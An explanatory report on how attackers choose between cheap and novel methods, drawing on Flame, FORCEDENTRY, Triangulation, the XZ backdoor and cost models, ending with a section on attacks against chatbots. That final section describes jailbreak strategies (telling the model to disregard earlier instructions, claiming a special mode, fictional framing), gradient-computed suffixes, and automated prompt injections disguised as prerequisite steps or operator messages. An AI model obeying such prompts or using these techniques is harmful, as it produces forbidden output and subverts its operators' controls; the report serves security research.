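A digital signature covers a short summary of a file, called a hash, instead of the whole file. MD5, a hash function from 1991, reduces any file to 128 bits. If two files have the same hash (a collision), a signature on one is also valid for the other. Flame's creators prepared two certificates with the same MD5 hash, one that looked harmless and one that let its holder sign software. They got a Microsoft licensing service to sign the first and copied the signature to the second.

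Researchers had produced MD5 collisions since 2004 and, in work published in 2009, had used one to forge a certificate authority's credentials. Microsoft had been moving away from MD5 since at least 2008 but overlooked this licensing service. The weakness was therefore widely known, and removing MD5 everywhere would have prevented the attack.

Only the method of finding the collision was new. Marc Stevens of CWI, a Dutch research institute, had expected to find his own published method in Flame. Instead he found a variant nobody had described, and said that designing it had taken "world-class cryptanalysis". However, Fillinger and Stevens later estimated in *Reverse-engineering of the cryptanalytic attack used in the Flame super-malware* that each collision needed about 2^49.3 runs of MD5's core function, about 27 times the 2^44.55 needed by the published method. That would take some 40,000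 hours on one processor core. With 560 cores, the attackers could have made an attempt every three days.

Fillinger and Stevens conclude that the attack took real expertise but showed no sign of superior techniques. They add that free tools, available since mid-2009, might have been enough, in which case the attackers chose something they had already built. A new technique in an elite operation is therefore weak evidence that the operation needed one. Attackers also appear to use unpublished cryptography in this way very rarely. Network Computing quotes the cryptographer Matt Blaze, who could think of no other example outside espionage or war.

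FORCEDENTRY, by contrast, used a new method because the ordinary one was unavailable. NSO Group, which sells phone spyware to governments, used it to infect iPhones through iMessage without the owner touching anything. Citizen Lab (2021), a research group that investigates such spyware, found it on a Saudi activist's phone. The attackers sent a PDF with a name ending in ".gif". Apple's software identified the file type from its contents, not its name, and passed an image inside it to a decoder for JBIG2, a 1990s format for scanned pages.

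The decoder had an integer overflow, a familiar arithmetic mistake. It counted the image's symbols with a 32-bit number, and the attackers supplied so many that the count wrapped round to a small value. The decoder then reserved too little memory and wrote past the end of it. The attackers had arranged the memory so that the extra data changed the recorded height of the page. The decoder then treated a vast stretch of memory as part of the picture, so drawing commands could read and change it.

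At that point an exploit usually has to calculate where things are in memory. In a browser, attackers can do this in JavaScript, but an image decoder has no scripting language and goes through its list of commands only once. Beer and Groß (2021), of Project Zero, describe how NSO did the calculations with the image format's own drawing commands. JBIG2 can combine two pieces of an image with logical operations such as AND and XOR. XOR with 1 flips a bit, and flipping the result of an AND gives a NAND gate, from which one can build any digital circuit. NSO used more than 70,000 drawing commands to build a small computer with registers and a 64-bit adder, and ran the next stage of the attack on it.

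Fixing the integer overflow was enough to break the exploit. Stone presented FORCEDENTRY as an example of what attackers would have to do if defenders made zero-days hard. NSO does not seem to have used its technique regularly, though. A later NSO exploit also hid in an iMessage image and used another obscure compression format. Google Project Zero's *An analysis of the NSO BLASTPASS iMessage exploit* (2025) says the initial guess, that this exploit contained a similar improvised computer, was completely wrong.

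### Trusted parts that turned out to be unsafe

Operation Triangulation also attacked iPhones through iMessage, and its victims included staff of the security firm Kaspersky. Larin, Bezvershenko and Kucherin (2023), who analysed the attack at Kaspersky, call it the most sophisticated chain of exploits they have seen. The first of its four zero-days was in a font instruction that had been in Apple's code since the early 1990s. Another was an integer overflow in the kernel, which let the attackers read and write all the phone's physical memory. Larin describes this step as "easy" and "extremely reliable" in iTnews' *"Forgotten" debugging registers enabled Triangulation exploit against iPhones*.

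On older phones that would have been enough. Newer iPhones have hardware meant to protect the most sensitive parts of memory even from someone who controls the rest. The attackers bypassed it by writing data, a destination address and a checksum to certain hardware registers, and the chip then wrote the data to that address. Larin and colleagues could not find these registers in Apple's firmware, its published source code or the files that list a device's hardware. They think engineers probably used the feature for testing, or left it in by mistake.

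It is still not known how the attackers learned of it. They had to know where the registers were, what each one did and in what order to use them. The checksum relied on a table that the analysts could not find in any software they searched. Another researcher later recognised the checksum as an error-correcting code, which makes it more plausible that the attackers worked out the details by experiment, but somebody may also have leaked them.

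This bypass broke a guarantee that Apple had good reason to trust, so it comes closer to a new class than FORCEDENTRY does. But attacking through forgotten hardware features had a precedent. In 2019, Larin himself had described how he took control of PlayStation disc drives through registers that the firmware no longer used.

A contributor used the trust he had earned to plant a backdoor in XZ Utils, a free compression package included in most versions of Linux. From 2021 somebody using the name Jia Tan contributed useful work, while other accounts, probably fake, pressed the overworked maintainer to accept help. Jia Tan became a co-maintainer and in February 2024 released a version with the backdoor hidden in it. He disguised the malicious code as test data. A script that appeared in the release files but not in the public code history inserted the code when someone built the package. On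 some systems the backdoor changed the program that handles remote logins so that anyone with the attacker's secret key could run commands.

Andres Freund, a Microsoft engineer, exposed the backdoor on 29 March 2024 after investigating why logins on his test machine took half a second longer than usual. By then it had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and there are no known victims. Nobody has publicly established who Jia Tan was, though many researchers suspect a state. Jia Tan was unusually patient and careful about concealment, but taking over a package by volunteering to maintain it was not new. An attacker had done the same in 2018 with event-stream, a popular JavaScript package.

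### What state groups do most of the time

Rob Joyce, then head of the US National Security Agency's hacking unit, told a security conference in January 2016 that people overestimate how much states rely on zero-days. He said that persistence and focus will get an attacker into a big corporate network without one, and that many other routes are easier and less risky. Joyce might have had reasons to play down his unit's secret exploits, but investigators of other countries' operations report much the same.

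State groups also tend to choose ordinary flaws when they do use zero-days. Charrier and colleagues found that just over half of the zero-days they attributed to state espionage groups in 2025 were in security appliances and devices at the edge of a network. Such products commonly failed to check input or to check users' permissions properly. Chinese groups, the most prolific state users of zero-days, also appear to share exploits with one another and to attack newly published flaws faster than they used to. In one campaign, intruders linked to China stole technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code, which they could search for more flaws.

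Attackers may need only a guessed password to break into even a very valuable, well-defended target. In November 2023, Russian state hackers entered Microsoft's network by trying common passwords until one worked on an old test account that had no second login step. They then read senior executives' email.

### When a new technique is worth the trouble

These operations used new techniques mainly at the steps where ordinary methods would not have worked. NSO needed its improvised computer because the decoder had no scripting language. The Triangulation attackers used an easy kernel flaw where they could, and used the hidden registers only to get past the hardware protection. Stuxnet's developers had no established way to wear out centrifuges without the operators noticing.

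Attackers seem to use new techniques when the target is valuable enough to justify the work and there is no easier way in, and usually when they also need to stay hidden. The intrusion at Microsoft shows that even a valuable, well-defended target does not require new techniques if an easier way in exists. The need for secrecy can lead attackers to new techniques, which explains Stuxnet's replayed readings, but it can also favour stolen passwords, because an unusual exploit attracts the attention of anyone who finds it.

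The resources involved were large for a single attack but within the means of a medium-sized company. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, plus testers, managers and a replica of the plant's equipment. A spyware vendor can also spread its costs over many customers. Beer and Groß point out that NSO's sales gave such capabilities to governments that could not have developed them.

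Flame fits these conditions least well if free tools would have been enough, though its creators may have developed their method before the tools came out in 2009. Five cases are too few to establish a rule, and analysts chose to study them because they were extraordinary.

Google's findings for 2025 fit the conditions better. Attackers escaped from browser sandboxes several times that year, using parts of the operating system or the graphics hardware rather than a general flaw in the sandbox itself. In one case on Windows, Chrome failed to check for a special value in messages between its processes, which let attackers take over more privileged processes. Several attacks on phones needed chains of three or more flaws. Charrier and colleagues attribute such changes to better defences, which stop simpler exploits.

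### How long the operations stayed hidden

Analysts can study only the operations whose secrecy failed, and it often took years to fail.

| Operation | Earliest known use | Exposed | Delay | How it came to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, first version | November 2007 | Early 2013 | About 5 years | Researchers recognised an old sample after studying later versions |
| Stuxnet, later versions | June 2009 | June 2010 | 1 year | An antivirus company came across it |
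| Flame | 2010, perhaps 2007 | May 2012 | 2 to 5 years | Iranian and foreign investigators found it |
| FORCEDENTRY | February 2021 | September 2021 | 7 months | Specialists examined an activist's phone |
| Operation Triangulation | 2019 | June 2023 | About 4 years | A security firm noticed odd traffic from its own staff's phones |
| XZ Utils backdoor | February 2024 | March 2024 | 5 weeks | An engineer looked into slow logins |

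The starting date for Triangulation comes from Vumetric's *iPhone Triangulation attack abused undocumented hardware feature* (2023), but any of these operations may have begun earlier than the table shows. Someone submitted the first version of Stuxnet to a public malware scanner in 2007, but no antivirus company understood what it was. Langner thinks it might never have been found without the noisier later version.

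These delays also mean that the public record undercounts recent new techniques. Suppose states begin one highly original operation each year, and each operation has a 20% chance a year of being exposed. After five years, an average of about 2.3 of the five would be public (the sum of 1 − 0.8^*k* for *k* from 1 to 5). With a 5% chance a year, the average would be about 0.7. These rates are invented, but they show that states could be using new techniques steadily even if few become public for several years.

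The exposed cases are also unrepresentative. The Triangulation attackers targeted people who analyse malware for a living, and the activist in the FORCEDENTRY case had access to experts, but most victims have neither advantage. Attackers who delete their traces, as Triangulation's did, are less likely to appear in the record.

We can't assume that most of the missing operations used new techniques. In February 2024, American agencies reported that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state group, had kept access to some critical infrastructure networks for at least five years, relying heavily on valid accounts and on tools already installed on its victims' machines.

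## What attacks cost, and where attackers go when a cheap route closes

States and spyware companies used new techniques mostly at steps where nothing easier would work. Criminals seem to choose similarly, but they also have to make a profit. A simple model of their choice explains why they don't use new classes of attack and predicts when they might start.

### A model of the attacker's choice

In the model, an attacker compares the routes into a target and picks the one with the highest expected profit:

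expected profit = value of success × chance of success − cost

An attacker could use a phishing kit (ready-made software for running fake login pages), use an n-day, buy a zero-day that belongs to a familiar class, or pay a research team to find a new class. The table compares these four routes for a target worth $100,000 to the attacker and one worth $2 million. The numbers are invented, but the zero-day's cost is within the range of real prices given below.

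| Route | Cost | Chance of success | Expected profit, $100,000 target | Expected profit, $2 million target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing kit | $5,000 | 60% | $55,000 | $1,195,000 |
| N-day | $20,000 | 60% | $40,000 | $1,180,000 |
| Bought zero-day | $150,000 | 65% | −$85,000 | $1,150,000 |
| Research into a new class | $1,000,000 | 70% | −$930,000 | $400,000 |

Phishing is the best choice against both targets. Suppose the targets give their staff login devices that don't work on fake pages, which cuts phishing's chance of success to 4%. Phishing now loses $1,000 on average against the smaller target and makes only $75,000 against the larger one, so the attacker uses the n-day against both. If the targets also start patching quickly, which cuts the n-day's chance of success to 4% too, no attack on the smaller target is profitable, so the attacker gives up on it. Against the larger one,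 the attacker buys a zero-day and expects to make $1,150,000.

A new class becomes the best option only after another round of hardening. Suppose better software makes zero-days from familiar classes scarce and unreliable, so that one costs $600,000 and works 20% of the time. Buying one loses $200,000 on average, while the research project still has an expected profit of $400,000, so the attacker pays for the research.

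The new class had the highest chance of success from the start, but the attacker didn't use it until three cheaper routes had closed. The model therefore predicts that attackers will leave new classes unused because of their cost, so disuse is not evidence that these classes are harmless.

Research pays off sooner if the attacker can reuse the result. At a 70% chance of success, an attack on a $100,000 target earns $70,000 on average, so a $1 million project would pay for itself after 15 targets. It would become more profitable than phishing after 67 targets, if phishing still cost $5,000 per target and the new method cost nothing extra to repeat. But each use gives defenders another chance to notice the method and fix the flaw.

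The model fits governments less well. The value of an enemy's secrets is hard to express in dollars, and getting caught may do a government more harm than the expense of the attack. If success is valuable enough, the attacker will care much more about the chance of success than about the price.

### Why most possible attacks do not pay

Many criminals go after large numbers of people rather than choosing one company and comparing ways in. *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale* (Herley, 2016) explains why many attacks that work against one person would fail as a business.

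Traditional security advice is based on a model in which one defender faces one determined attacker and so has to block every possible attack. Herley points out that this model cannot describe the internet's two billion users, who would outnumber criminals a thousand to one even if there were two million criminals. The model also fails to explain why most people ignore most security advice and regularly escape harm.

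A criminal has to find a victim, break in and turn the access into money. To make a profit, the average gain from all attempts, including the failures, must exceed the average cost. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) illustrates this with passwords based on pets. A dog's name may occasionally get a criminal into a bank account, but finding out the names of a million users' dogs would cost far more than it would bring in.

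Some attacks avoid this problem because their cost barely rises with the number of targets. Sending two million phishing emails costs little more than sending one million. Herley calls such attacks scalable and argues that they are a minority of attack types, since an attack isn't scalable if it requires any work for each victim. Scalable attacks are also easy to notice, which attracts defenders and competing attackers.

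For the other attacks, criminals need a cheap way to recognise good targets. Suppose one person in 10,000 is worth attacking and the attacker needs one success in every 20 attempts to make a profit. The attacker then needs a visible sign that is about 500 times as common among worthwhile targets as among everyone else (1/20 divided by 1/10,000). Herley compares this with mammograms, which are about 14.5 times as likely to be positive for a woman with breast cancer as for one without it. A sign as informative as a mammogram would give the attacker only about one success in 690 attempts.

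Herley applies the same reasoning to physical side channels, such as picking up screen contents or keystrokes from nearby. If one device in 100,000 is worth spying on, the attack is profitable only if the sign used to pick targets is 5,000 times as common among those devices as among the rest. An attack can therefore work every time in a laboratory and still lose money in practice.

This also suggests that large companies should expect more inventive attacks. In *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, Herley argues that attackers who work on victims one at a time need value to be visible and concentrated in a few people. Large companies fit this description well, because anyone can look up roughly how much money they have.

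Herley's argument is stronger on the costs of attacking than on what attackers can earn. He observes that banks can reverse most transfers, so thieves with stolen passwords need accomplices to move the money on. He also cites an estimate that a network of hijacked computers responsible for a third of the world's spam in 2010 earned its owners just $2.7 million. But he mentions ransomware only briefly, as working best on people without good backups. It has since become one of the main ways to make money from intrusions, mostly because criminals found a way to charge for access they already knew how to get. A route can therefore become profitable even if its cost and chance of success stay the same.

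### What two million attack records show

Allodi, Massacci and Williams (2021), in *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model*, tested a similar idea on records of real attacks. They assume that writing an exploit takes a lot of work at the start, while keeping an existing one running takes very little. Attackers should then keep using an old exploit until so many owners have patched that it no longer earns enough. In their model, the time before an attacker adds a new exploit is

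*T* = (1/δ) ln[*C*/*r* − δ*M*/(λ + δ)]

Here *C* is the cost of developing the new exploit, *r* is the revenue from each compromised machine, and *M* is the number of additional machines the new exploit would reach. The rate at which owners patch is λ, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait is longer if the exploit costs more and shorter if it reaches more additional machines. If it works only on machines the attacker can already break into, *M* is zero and the attacker has little reason to write it. The common assumption that attackers will use any flaw they can is the special case in which a new exploit costs nothing.

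The data came from the security firm Symantec, whose products recorded attacks on more than a million computers for up to three years each. Allodi and colleagues looked at pairs of attacks on the same computer and noted how many days apart they were and whether they used the same flaw. If attackers avoid unnecessary work, most pairs should use the same flaw. The rarest pairs should be those where the second attack uses a different flaw in the same version of the same program, because the first exploit would already work against that version.

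For every type of software, attacks that exploited the same flaw again were the most common. A later attack was more likely to use the old flaw than a new one until about 800 days had passed. Among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the work, estimated that an exploit lasts two years before another replaces it.

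Attackers often used two different flaws in Internet Explorer 7, but this apparent exception supports the model because the second exploit took almost no work to write. The two flaws were very similar, and the code for one exploit was essentially the code for the other with the parts rearranged and the variables renamed.

The evidence is less clear for servers, where the two rarer kinds of pair were about equally common. The model also explained only about a tenth of the variation in how many machines were attacked. Allodi and colleagues accept that the pattern could have other causes, such as a shortage of people who can write exploits. They think a shortage is unlikely because many sellers compete in underground markets.

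For this report, the study's main limitation is that it would have missed most attacks from an unknown class. Symantec could record only attacks its products recognised, and the study used only those it could match to a publicly listed vulnerability. It also covers mass attackers but not specialists who pursue a few valuable targets. Still, it shows that ordinary criminals put off even fairly routine development work, so few of them are likely to pay for research into new classes.

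### The price of a zero-day

The best public figures on what specialists spend come from RAND, an American research organisation. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) examined more than 200 zero-day exploits that a private group, code-named BUSBY, collected between 2002 and 2016.

BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to write a working exploit after finding a usable flaw. Almost a third of the exploits took a week or less, and a tenth took more than 90 days. BUSBY's data didn't include the time spent finding the flaw. That usually took longer, about a month on average according to exploit developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed. Ablon and Bogart calculate that the labour for one exploit costs about $30,000, assuming a salary of $150,000 plus 40% for other employment costs. This leaves out test equipment and failed searches, so the true average cost is higher.

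That is the cost of a new instance of a known class. About half of the 127 exploits that Ablon and Bogart analysed for lifespan used memory corruption, and most of the rest used logic flaws or other mistakes in handling memory. Experience makes such work cheaper. Someone who specialises in iPhones, for example, can often reuse code from earlier exploits. A team working on a new class has less code to reuse and may spend months on an idea that does not work. The RAND figures don't include an estimate for such a project, and the $1 million in the example could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

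BUSBY's exploits also lasted a long time, on average 6.9 years from the discovery of the flaw until the public learned of it. A quarter lasted less than a year and a half, and another quarter more than nine and a half years. In a typical year, outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile. An attacker with a handful of such exploits rarely runs out, and so is under little pressure to find a new class of attack. These numbers come from one group, though, which withheld some exploits for operational reasons.

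Zero-days sell for more than they cost to make, because buyers pay for scarcity and for what the exploit lets them do. Ablon and Bogart report that most zero-days sold to governments went for $50,000 to $100,000, and some for as much as $300,000. Criminals paid $30,000 to $50,000 for a Flash exploit. A full set of exploits for an iPhone could cost much more, but rarely reached $1 million. These prices are uncertain, because sellers often exaggerate to people who might publish them.

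Exploits for the hardest targets have since become much more expensive. In 2024 the broker Crowdfense advertised $5 million to $7 million for a set of exploits that could take over an iPhone. Apple raised its highest standard reward for reporting flaws from $200,000 in 2016 to $2 million in late 2025. Better defences probably explain much of this, although more buyers with more money would also push prices up. In the model, phones have moved some way towards the stage where researching new methods becomes worthwhile.

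### What cheaper discovery would change

If research cost less, attackers might use new classes before defenders had closed any of the easier routes. The research project beats phishing once it costs less than $205,000 for the $2 million target, or less than $15,000 for the $100,000 target.

But anything that made it cheaper to find new classes would probably make it cheaper to find familiar flaws too. If both the zero-day and the research project cost a tenth as much, the zero-day makes $1,285,000 on the larger target and the new class $1,300,000. The new class makes more only because the example gives it a slightly better chance of success. On the smaller target, phishing is still the most profitable route and the new class loses $30,000. So cheaper discovery should change attacks on very valuable targets first, and might make little difference to ordinary crime for some time.

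The copied Internet Explorer exploit is a small example of what attackers do when adding a second exploit takes almost no effort. They would normally have made do with one, but they used both. AI may reduce the effort of finding vulnerabilities much more widely.

Defenders would also benefit from cheaper discovery. If software companies used it to find and fix most of their familiar flaws, zero-days from known classes would become scarce, as in the last round of hardening in the example. Companies might also find new classes before attackers did. The effect depends on which kinds of flaw become cheaper to find and how quickly owners install the fixes. In the model, past disuse results from costs that can change, so it isn't safe to assume that it will continue.

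### Memory flaws after the first defences

The model predicts that when defenders close a cheap route, some attackers will give up and the rest will move to the next cheapest. In cases where defenders did close a route, attackers mostly moved to easier targets or to similar, already known methods, and only occasionally to something new.

BUSBY contains one of the clearest cases. Programs keep data in two main areas of memory. The stack holds the working data of running functions, including the address to which each function should return. The heap holds data that the program requests space for as it runs. Before 2007, overflows on the stack were easier to exploit because its layout is simpler, so software companies concentrated their defences there. One defence puts a secret value next to the return address and stops the program if the value has changed. Another places the stack at a random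 location.

Ablon and Bogart found that BUSBY's developers responded by moving to the heap, which was harder to exploit but less protected. By 2010, new heap defences had removed that advantage. The developers kept producing memory-corruption exploits at the same rate throughout, and each took about as long to develop as before. This looks like almost complete displacement, but the comparison covers only 101 exploits from an unusually skilled team.

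Microsoft's data on exploited flaws in its software show a similar change on a larger scale. Stack overflows were the most common kind in the mid-2000s but had become rare by 2012, when the most common was use-after-free, another old kind of memory corruption. Defences on the stack were probably one cause of the decline. Programmers also had better tools for finding stack overflows before release, so attackers had fewer to exploit.

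Attention from researchers can have the same effect as a technical defence. After researchers learned that attackers had exploited a flaw in how Windows handles fonts, so many people looked for similar flaws that they "essentially" wiped out the whole class, according to Ablon and Bogart. Some researchers decided that font flaws were no longer worth looking for because others would soon find the same ones. This work made Windows harder to attack, but font flaws remained useful elsewhere. The Triangulation attackers later used one to break into iPhones.

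### From browsers to the systems around them

Browsers are a more recent example. Attackers used many browser zero-days in 2021 and 2022, but Charrier and colleagues found that browsers accounted for less than 10% of the zero-days exploited in 2025. They take this as a sign that browser defences are working.

Attackers have kept using zero-days, and the yearly total has stayed between 60 and 100 since 2021. Zero-days in operating systems, for both computers and phones, went from 33 in 2023 to 31 in 2024 and 39 in 2025, and their share of the total rose from 33% to 44%. The number in business software and equipment also grew. This pattern fits attackers moving to other targets much better than it fits a general fall in attacks.

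Even attacks that started in a browser increasingly relied on components outside it. A web page can send drawing commands, which the browser passes to the graphics chip maker's software. In two attacks on Android phones, a particular series of commands triggered a memory error in that software, a use-after-free in one case and a write outside the permitted area in the other. Browser makers had strengthened the sandbox, so attackers found old kinds of flaw in a component the browser still had to use.

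Some attackers avoided the strongest defences. Charrier and colleagues describe malicious images aimed at Samsung phones, which apparently arrived through WhatsApp. A Samsung service that scanned the owner's pictures opened the malicious images with an image library that had no sandbox of its own and lacked several modern protections. With one memory flaw, an attacker could run code and reach all the photos and videos on the phone. Google could not confirm that attackers had used this flaw before Samsung patched it, but attackers did use two other image flaws as zero-days under the same conditions.

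Attackers used the Android notification flaw, the best candidate for a new class of attack in 2025, to escape Chrome's sandbox. If it does count as new, it is a case of better defences leading attackers to a new class. Most of the other sandbox escapes used familiar flaws.

The numbers may exaggerate the shift. Charrier and colleagues think attackers have become better at hiding, which would make browser attacks harder to observe. Better defences can also raise the count of zero-days without an increase in attacks, because an attacker who once needed one flaw may now need three. Researchers also recovered more complete sets of exploits in 2025 than before, so they counted flaws they would previously have missed. Attackers have fairly clearly changed which flaws they use, but whether they now carry out more or fewer attacks is less clear.

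### Bank cards after the chip

Britain's switch to chip cards in the mid-2000s is a useful example because banks measured losses in money. A thief could copy a card's magnetic stripe and make a working duplicate. Chips were much harder to copy, and customers had to enter a PIN instead of signing.

Criminals moved to purchases where the chip in British payment cards made no difference. According to the payments industry's figures, losses from lost and stolen cards roughly halved between 2004 and 2008, while losses from online, phone and mail-order purchases roughly doubled. Criminals also copied the cards' magnetic stripes and used the copies in countries whose machines did not yet check the chip. They already knew both methods, and the chip made them more attractive than the alternatives.

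Whether total fraud fell depends on the year in which the comparison ends. It fell in the first two years, through 2006, so criminals had not immediately replaced everything they lost in shops. By 2008 it was higher than before the switch, and a study that ended then would have found complete displacement. Over the next three years it fell well below its old level, as banks got better at checking online payments and more countries adopted chips.

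Online shopping was also growing quickly, so online fraud would have increased even without chips. The doubling therefore overstates how many criminals moved online because shops had become harder to cheat.

A few attackers did try something new. In 2010, researchers at Cambridge showed that a small device between a stolen card and the shop's terminal could make the terminal accept any PIN. A gang in France later built such devices into stolen cards and used them in shops. Allodi and colleagues describe criminals who attack chip cards as quick to update a small set of methods, unlike the mass attackers in their own data, who update slowly. The model would predict this for a profitable target with few easy attacks left. Even so, the new method caused much smaller losses than ordinary online fraud.

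### Stolen passwords after login codes

Multi-factor login requires something besides a password, such as a code from the user's phone. This extra step makes a stolen password much less useful on its own, so criminals developed ways to get past it.

A fake login page can pass the victim's password and code to the real site as the victim types them. The real site then issues a session token, which keeps a user logged in, and the attacker captures it. Other attackers send approval requests to someone's phone until the person accepts one, or persuade a phone company to transfer the victim's number to them. They may also call a company's help desk, pretend to be an employee and ask for a new login device.

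These methods are new in their details but rely on deception and stolen session tokens, which attackers had used for years. An intruder who exploited Heartbleed in 2014 also used stolen tokens to get past two-factor login. Better login devices check the site's address, which defeats fake login pages, but a caller can still talk the help desk into registering another device.

Attackers can also look for an account without the extra step, as the Russian group that broke into Microsoft in 2023 did.

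In recent breach figures, voice phishing and exploits have risen and stolen credentials have declined, which is consistent with displacement. But slow patching and changes in counting also help explain these trends, and we can't tell from the figures how many criminals switched methods because of login codes or how many gave up.

Attackers who change methods are generally easier to see than attackers who quit. When someone switches from stolen passwords to help-desk calls, their new victims appear in the next year's statistics, but someone who gets another job because attacks no longer pay leaves no record. Case histories of attackers changing methods therefore probably make better defences look less effective than they are.

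These cases are also a poor guide to what would happen if defenders closed most of the familiar routes at once. BUSBY's developers could turn to the heap, card thieves could use stolen cards online, and password thieves could phone the help desk. Each group had another known method readily available, so most attackers never had to find out whether a new class of attack was worth developing.

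## How people attack chatbots in practice

People can attack a machine-learning system the old way, with plain wording and ordinary tricks, or they can compute an input that makes the model fail. Computed inputs count as a new class of attack because a model's good results on normal test data gave no assurance against them. If the sceptic is right, attackers should mostly ignore computed inputs.

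### Real attackers and machine-learning filters

Before chatbots became popular, attacks on machine learning were mostly attempts to get past filters for spam, phishing or malware. Researchers had written many papers on doing this with gradients. A gradient measures how much a model's output would change if each part of the input changed slightly, so an attacker can use it to choose which changes to make. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for anyone using gradients this way outside a laboratory. The idea came from a research seminar where people from industry said that "real attackers guess".

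The team found no case involving gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of AI failures. A security company then gave them data from a phishing detector that its customers were using. In July 2022 the detector could not confidently classify about 9,000 web pages. Most were unlike anything in its training data. The team examined a small sample of the rest and found tricks that phishers had known for decades.

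Their account of Facebook's spam filter helps explain why attackers don't bother with gradients. The filter has four layers, and some of their checks don't use machine learning. The outer layers block large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn about the filter by sending it many trial messages. Spammers also get no immediate verdict, so they may not know what stopped them.

The team also looked at a 2021 contest in which participants had to get phishing pages past a detector with as few attempts as possible. Both the winners and the third-placed team relied only on their knowledge of phishing. The winners needed 320 attempts and the third-placed team 608, but the third-placed team was the first to submit a solution and the winners were the last. Apruzzese and colleagues conclude that researchers who measure an attack's effort only by the number of attempts overlook the time people spend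 on it.

"Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients" acknowledges that it cannot prove attackers never use gradients. Its phishing sample contained only pages that the detector was unsure about, so it would have missed any page that fooled the detector completely. The case studies also predate the boom in chatbots, which are easier to experiment on than Facebook's filter because they answer every message immediately.

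*Real Attackers* found no concrete evidence that intruders use gradients to evade detection. That still seems right, since *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats the finding. But attackers who don't compute gradients may still automate their guessing. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) points out that an attacker could run much the same search without gradients, by making random changes and keeping whichever works best.

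### Jailbreaks from forums and user logs

The first collections of real jailbreaks were small. *Jailbreaking ChatGPT via Prompt Engineering* (2023) used 78 from a single website, and *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) used 448 from forums, chat groups and code repositories. *Do Anything Now* (Shen, Chen and colleagues, 2023), the largest of these studies, gathered 15,140 prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord and prompt-sharing websites, and in public datasets, between December 2022 and December 2023. Users of those platforms had labelled 1,405 of the prompts as jailbreaks.

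The main strategies all used ordinary language. Attackers told the chatbot to disregard its earlier instructions, claimed that it was in a special mode with fewer rules, or set the request inside a fiction. Many prompts combined several strategies, and the average jailbreak was about one and a half times as long as a normal prompt. Most of the 803 accounts that shared jailbreaks did so only once, but 28 kept improving theirs for more than 100 days.

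Shen and colleagues tested the jailbreaks with a large set of forbidden questions, and the five best succeeded about 95% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The oldest of the five had been online for over 240 days. After OpenAI updated ChatGPT in November 2023, 71% of the jailbreaks worked less than 10% of the time. The most effective ones still worked 48% of the time, and changing 10% of their words raised this to 86%. Some software patches are similarly narrow, so attackers can exploit variants of the flaws they fixed.

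Jailbreaks change over time, but slowly. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, trained a detector on one month of examples from 2023 and tested it on later ones. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over nine months. Retraining the detector every week on labels it had produced itself kept it accurate, which suggests that most new jailbreaks resembled earlier ones.

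This supports the sceptic, but it can't show that computed attacks are rare, because Piet and colleagues left them out as uncommon and expensive. Forum collections also contain only what people chose to share, and someone with a valuable jailbreak has a reason to keep it private. Logs of real conversations avoid that problem, and two public sets together hold about one and a half million conversations. However, the logs come from anonymous platforms, and *JailbreakHunter* (2024) notes that people attempt jailbreaks more often on such platforms than on commercial ones.

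Better-funded attackers seem to use simple wording too. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes state-linked hackers who got Google's Gemini to help them look for software flaws by telling it to act as a security expert. PROMPTSPY, Android malware that sends requests to Gemini, similarly gives the model a harmless role before asking it how to operate the victim's phone.

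### What a gradient-based attack does

A language model writes its reply one token (a small piece of text) at a time, after assigning a probability to every possible next token. In a gradient-based jailbreak, the attacker adds filler text to a forbidden request to make the model likely to begin its reply by agreeing. A reply that begins this way often continues with the forbidden answer. If the attacker has a copy of the model, a program can use gradients to find the most promising changes to the filler, test them, keep the best and repeat. The finished filler usually looks like gibberish.

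*Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models* (Zou, Wang and colleagues, 2023) brought this method to chatbots. This was important because computation replaced human ingenuity, and because filler computed on one model sometimes worked on others. The early success rates need some caution because, according to *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models* (2023), an attack counted as successful if the reply contained none of a list of phrases typical of refusals. A useless answer could therefore count as a success.

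The method also takes a lot of computation. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) notes that producing 20 tokens of filler takes 500 rounds of 512 trials, or 256,000 trials in all. Copying a jailbreak from a forum takes almost no effort, so the cost model in the previous section would predict that few people compute their own. The paper calls gradient attacks on language models "still unreliable", because a small change in wording can have large and unpredictable effects, and recommends methods that work directly with readable text.

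### Human and automated attackers on the same defences

Nasr and colleagues, from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several other organisations, attacked 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. They used gradient-based attacks and two methods in which a language model writes the attacks. One method trains the model by rewarding it for successful attacks, and the other has it repeatedly rewrite the most successful attempts. They also ran an online contest with more than 500 human participants.

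The humans did best. On a subset of tasks used to compare them with the automated search, the humans succeeded 100% of the time and the search 69%. But the human figure counts a task as a success if even one of hundreds of people succeeded, so it doesn't show that a typical participant would have beaten the search.

The automated attacks looked much like human ones. Many presented the malicious task as a step the chatbot had to complete before it could do what the user wanted. Others imitated messages from the system's operator. A con artist could have thought of either, so the new search method mostly produced familiar kinds of deception. This fits the sceptic's view that new classes of attack are rare, but it also means that a familiar class can become much more dangerous when attackers automate the search.

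Automated attackers have since improved. In *GPT-Red*, Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026) describe a model that OpenAI trained to write prompt injections, using about as much computing power as it uses for the same stage of training its main products. They tested the model on scenarios from a 2025 contest in which people attacked AI agents. OpenAI's ordinary model GPT-5.5, with one attempt and no practice, did about as well as the human contestants. GPT-Red, which could try out its attacks on the target and revise them, did far better than both.

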